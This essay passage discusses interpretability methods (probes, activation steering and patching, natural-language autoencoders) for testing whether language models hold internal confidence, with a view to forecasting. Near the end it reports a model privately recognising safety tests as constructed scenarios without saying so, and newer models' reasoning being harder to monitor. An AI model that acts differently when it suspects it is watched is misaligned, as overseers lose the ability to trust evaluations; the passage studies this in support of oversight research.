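A probe trained on correct and incorrect answers learns how activations relate to whether an answer is correct. That relation may be useful to the researcher even if the model doesn't use it to make its forecast.

Suppose a model is usually wrong about football transfers and usually right about court hearings. Its activations will show the subject, because it needs the subject to write a sensible reply. A probe can learn from the labels that the model tends to be wrong about football, and give low confidence whenever that is the subject. Its readings would then be better calibrated than the model's statements, even if the model had no more doubt about football than about courts.

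At least one cue of this kind was available to a probe of the Eternis model. The model was right on 86–94% of the questions where the articles mentioned the correct answer, and on 26–33% of the others. If a tenth of the prompts mentioned the answer, and the model was right on 90% of those and 30% of the rest, a probe that detected only whether the answer was mentioned would have a ranking score of about 0.62. The actual probe scored much higher, at 0.76, but several such cues together could produce a score that high.

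In Sarfati and colleagues' control tests on the mathematics problems, probes trained on random labels or shuffled activations did no better than chance. These tests rule out some technical errors but not the football example, because the activations do contain information about the subject, and the subject is related to accuracy. A more relevant comparison would be a classifier given only the question and the articles and trained on the same outcomes. If it did as well as the probe, there would be little reason to think the probe had found the model's own confidence.

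Researchers could instead train the probe on the model's stated confidence. This would prevent the probe from learning from the outcomes, but it might then detect only the internal activity that determines the stated number. If the model overstates its confidence, the probe would too. Neither outcomes nor stated confidence is enough by itself to identify a belief.

### Changing the activations

An intervention can show whether a model uses the information that a probe detects. In *activation steering*, a researcher finds the average difference between the activations in high-confidence and low-confidence cases and adds a multiple of it to the activations in a new case:

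new activation = old activation + α × difference.

If a positive α raises the model's confidence and a negative α lowers it, the activations along that direction affect the output. *Activation patching* is similar but replaces activations with those from another run.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, did both with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They gave it trivia questions together with its own earlier answers and asked how confident it was. Steering worked at the line break immediately after the answer, which came before the request for a confidence rating. Since a token cannot take in information from later tokens, the model must have computed something like confidence before it processed that request.

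They also replaced the activations at that line break with those from a different question. If the model had low confidence on the other question, its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Activations from another high-confidence question had no such effect. This suggests that the replacement transferred confidence and not just the content of another answer.

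The experiment also supports the concern that probes can detect information the model doesn't use. Probes could read confidence from the token after the line break, but changing the activations there had almost no effect on the rating. A researcher who had only trained probes could not have known which of the two positions affected the rating.

The internal signal behind a model's stated confidence may still be a poor guide to its accuracy. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would state. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two probes' weights had a *cosine similarity* below 0.04, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The probes therefore relied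 on almost unrelated directions.

Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B stated an average confidence of 45% on mathematics problems. Strong steering along the stated-confidence direction lowered this to 18% or raised it to 86%, depending on which way the researchers pushed. The model was only rating its confidence, not solving the problems, so the steering did not affect its chance of solving them.

Two probes can have perpendicular weights and still give related readings. For example, if two activations always had the same value, a probe that used only the first and a probe that used only the second would have perpendicular weights but identical readings. Miao and Ungar guarded against this by finding ten directions for each quantity, and the two sets were almost as far apart as random ones. A more direct test would be to steer the model along the accuracy direction and see whether its stated confidence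 changed.

The researchers did show that the accuracy probe could correct the reports. For each question, they chose the amount of steering that should make the model state the probe's estimate. This reduced calibration error from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama and from 35.1 to 3.3 for another model, Mistral 7B. They conclude that the models have the right information but fail to report it. However, the researchers trained the probe on which answers were correct and then connected it to the report themselves, so the models may never have used that information as their degree of confidence.

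Some evidence connects internal confidence with decisions as well as reports. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) let models decline to answer multiple-choice questions. Gemma declined less often when they steered its internal confidence up, and more often when they steered it down. The confidence that models stated in a separate test also helped predict when they would decline, even after accounting for the probabilities of their answers. Yet stated confidence was worse than those probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. We might expect both results from a belief that guides behaviour but is sometimes mistaken.

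The steering result has a weakness. The researchers found the direction by comparing cases where the model strongly preferred an answer to declining with cases where that preference was slight. The probability of declining averaged 12% in the first group and 27% in the second. The direction could therefore represent reluctance to decline as well as confidence in an answer, and steering along it could then change the decision through that reluctance rather than through confidence.

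None of these interventions involved forecasts, and Sarfati and colleagues read the activations of their forecasters without altering them. To test a forecaster, a researcher could take a state that a probe reads as a 70% chance of inflation above 3% and push it towards 90%. If the state is a belief, the model should raise its forecast, lower its forecast for inflation of 3% or less, and accept bets that it had previously refused. If the researcher has only found a direction that makes the model print larger numbers, both forecasts should rise. The push would have to be moderate, because activations far outside their normal range could disrupt the model in ways unrelated to belief.

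### Translating activity into text

A probe detects only what a researcher trained it to detect. Newer tools produce an open-ended description of what the activations represent. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the language model they study. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Both are rewarded when the reconstruction is close to the original.

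Anthropic, which developed the method, used it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model had a chance to blackmail an engineer and declined. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the model's written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but the descriptions of its activations called the situation a "constructed scenario". Such descriptions appeared more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, but in most of them the model's written reasoning hardly ever mentioned being tested. If a forecasting model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, its forecasts in tests may differ from those it gives ordinary users.

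Anthropic's interpretability team now gives such work priority over its older aim of explaining networks completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that written reasoning may become less informative as models do more thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly.

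The method that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6 needs careful evaluation because its training does not directly reward true descriptions. A description only has to let the second model rebuild the activation, so it could mix accurate details with plausible inventions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods. The *Jacobian lens*, which lists concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers, has a different fault, since it relies on averages that noisy data can corrupt. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that discards the worst of these data and filters out spurious words.

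For forecasts, the descriptions would also need to convey degrees of confidence precisely. "Inflation will probably exceed 3%" could describe a belief of 60% or 80%. A researcher could add supporting evidence to the prompt one piece at a time and check whether the descriptions express more confidence, and whether they still do when the model's stated forecast stays the same.
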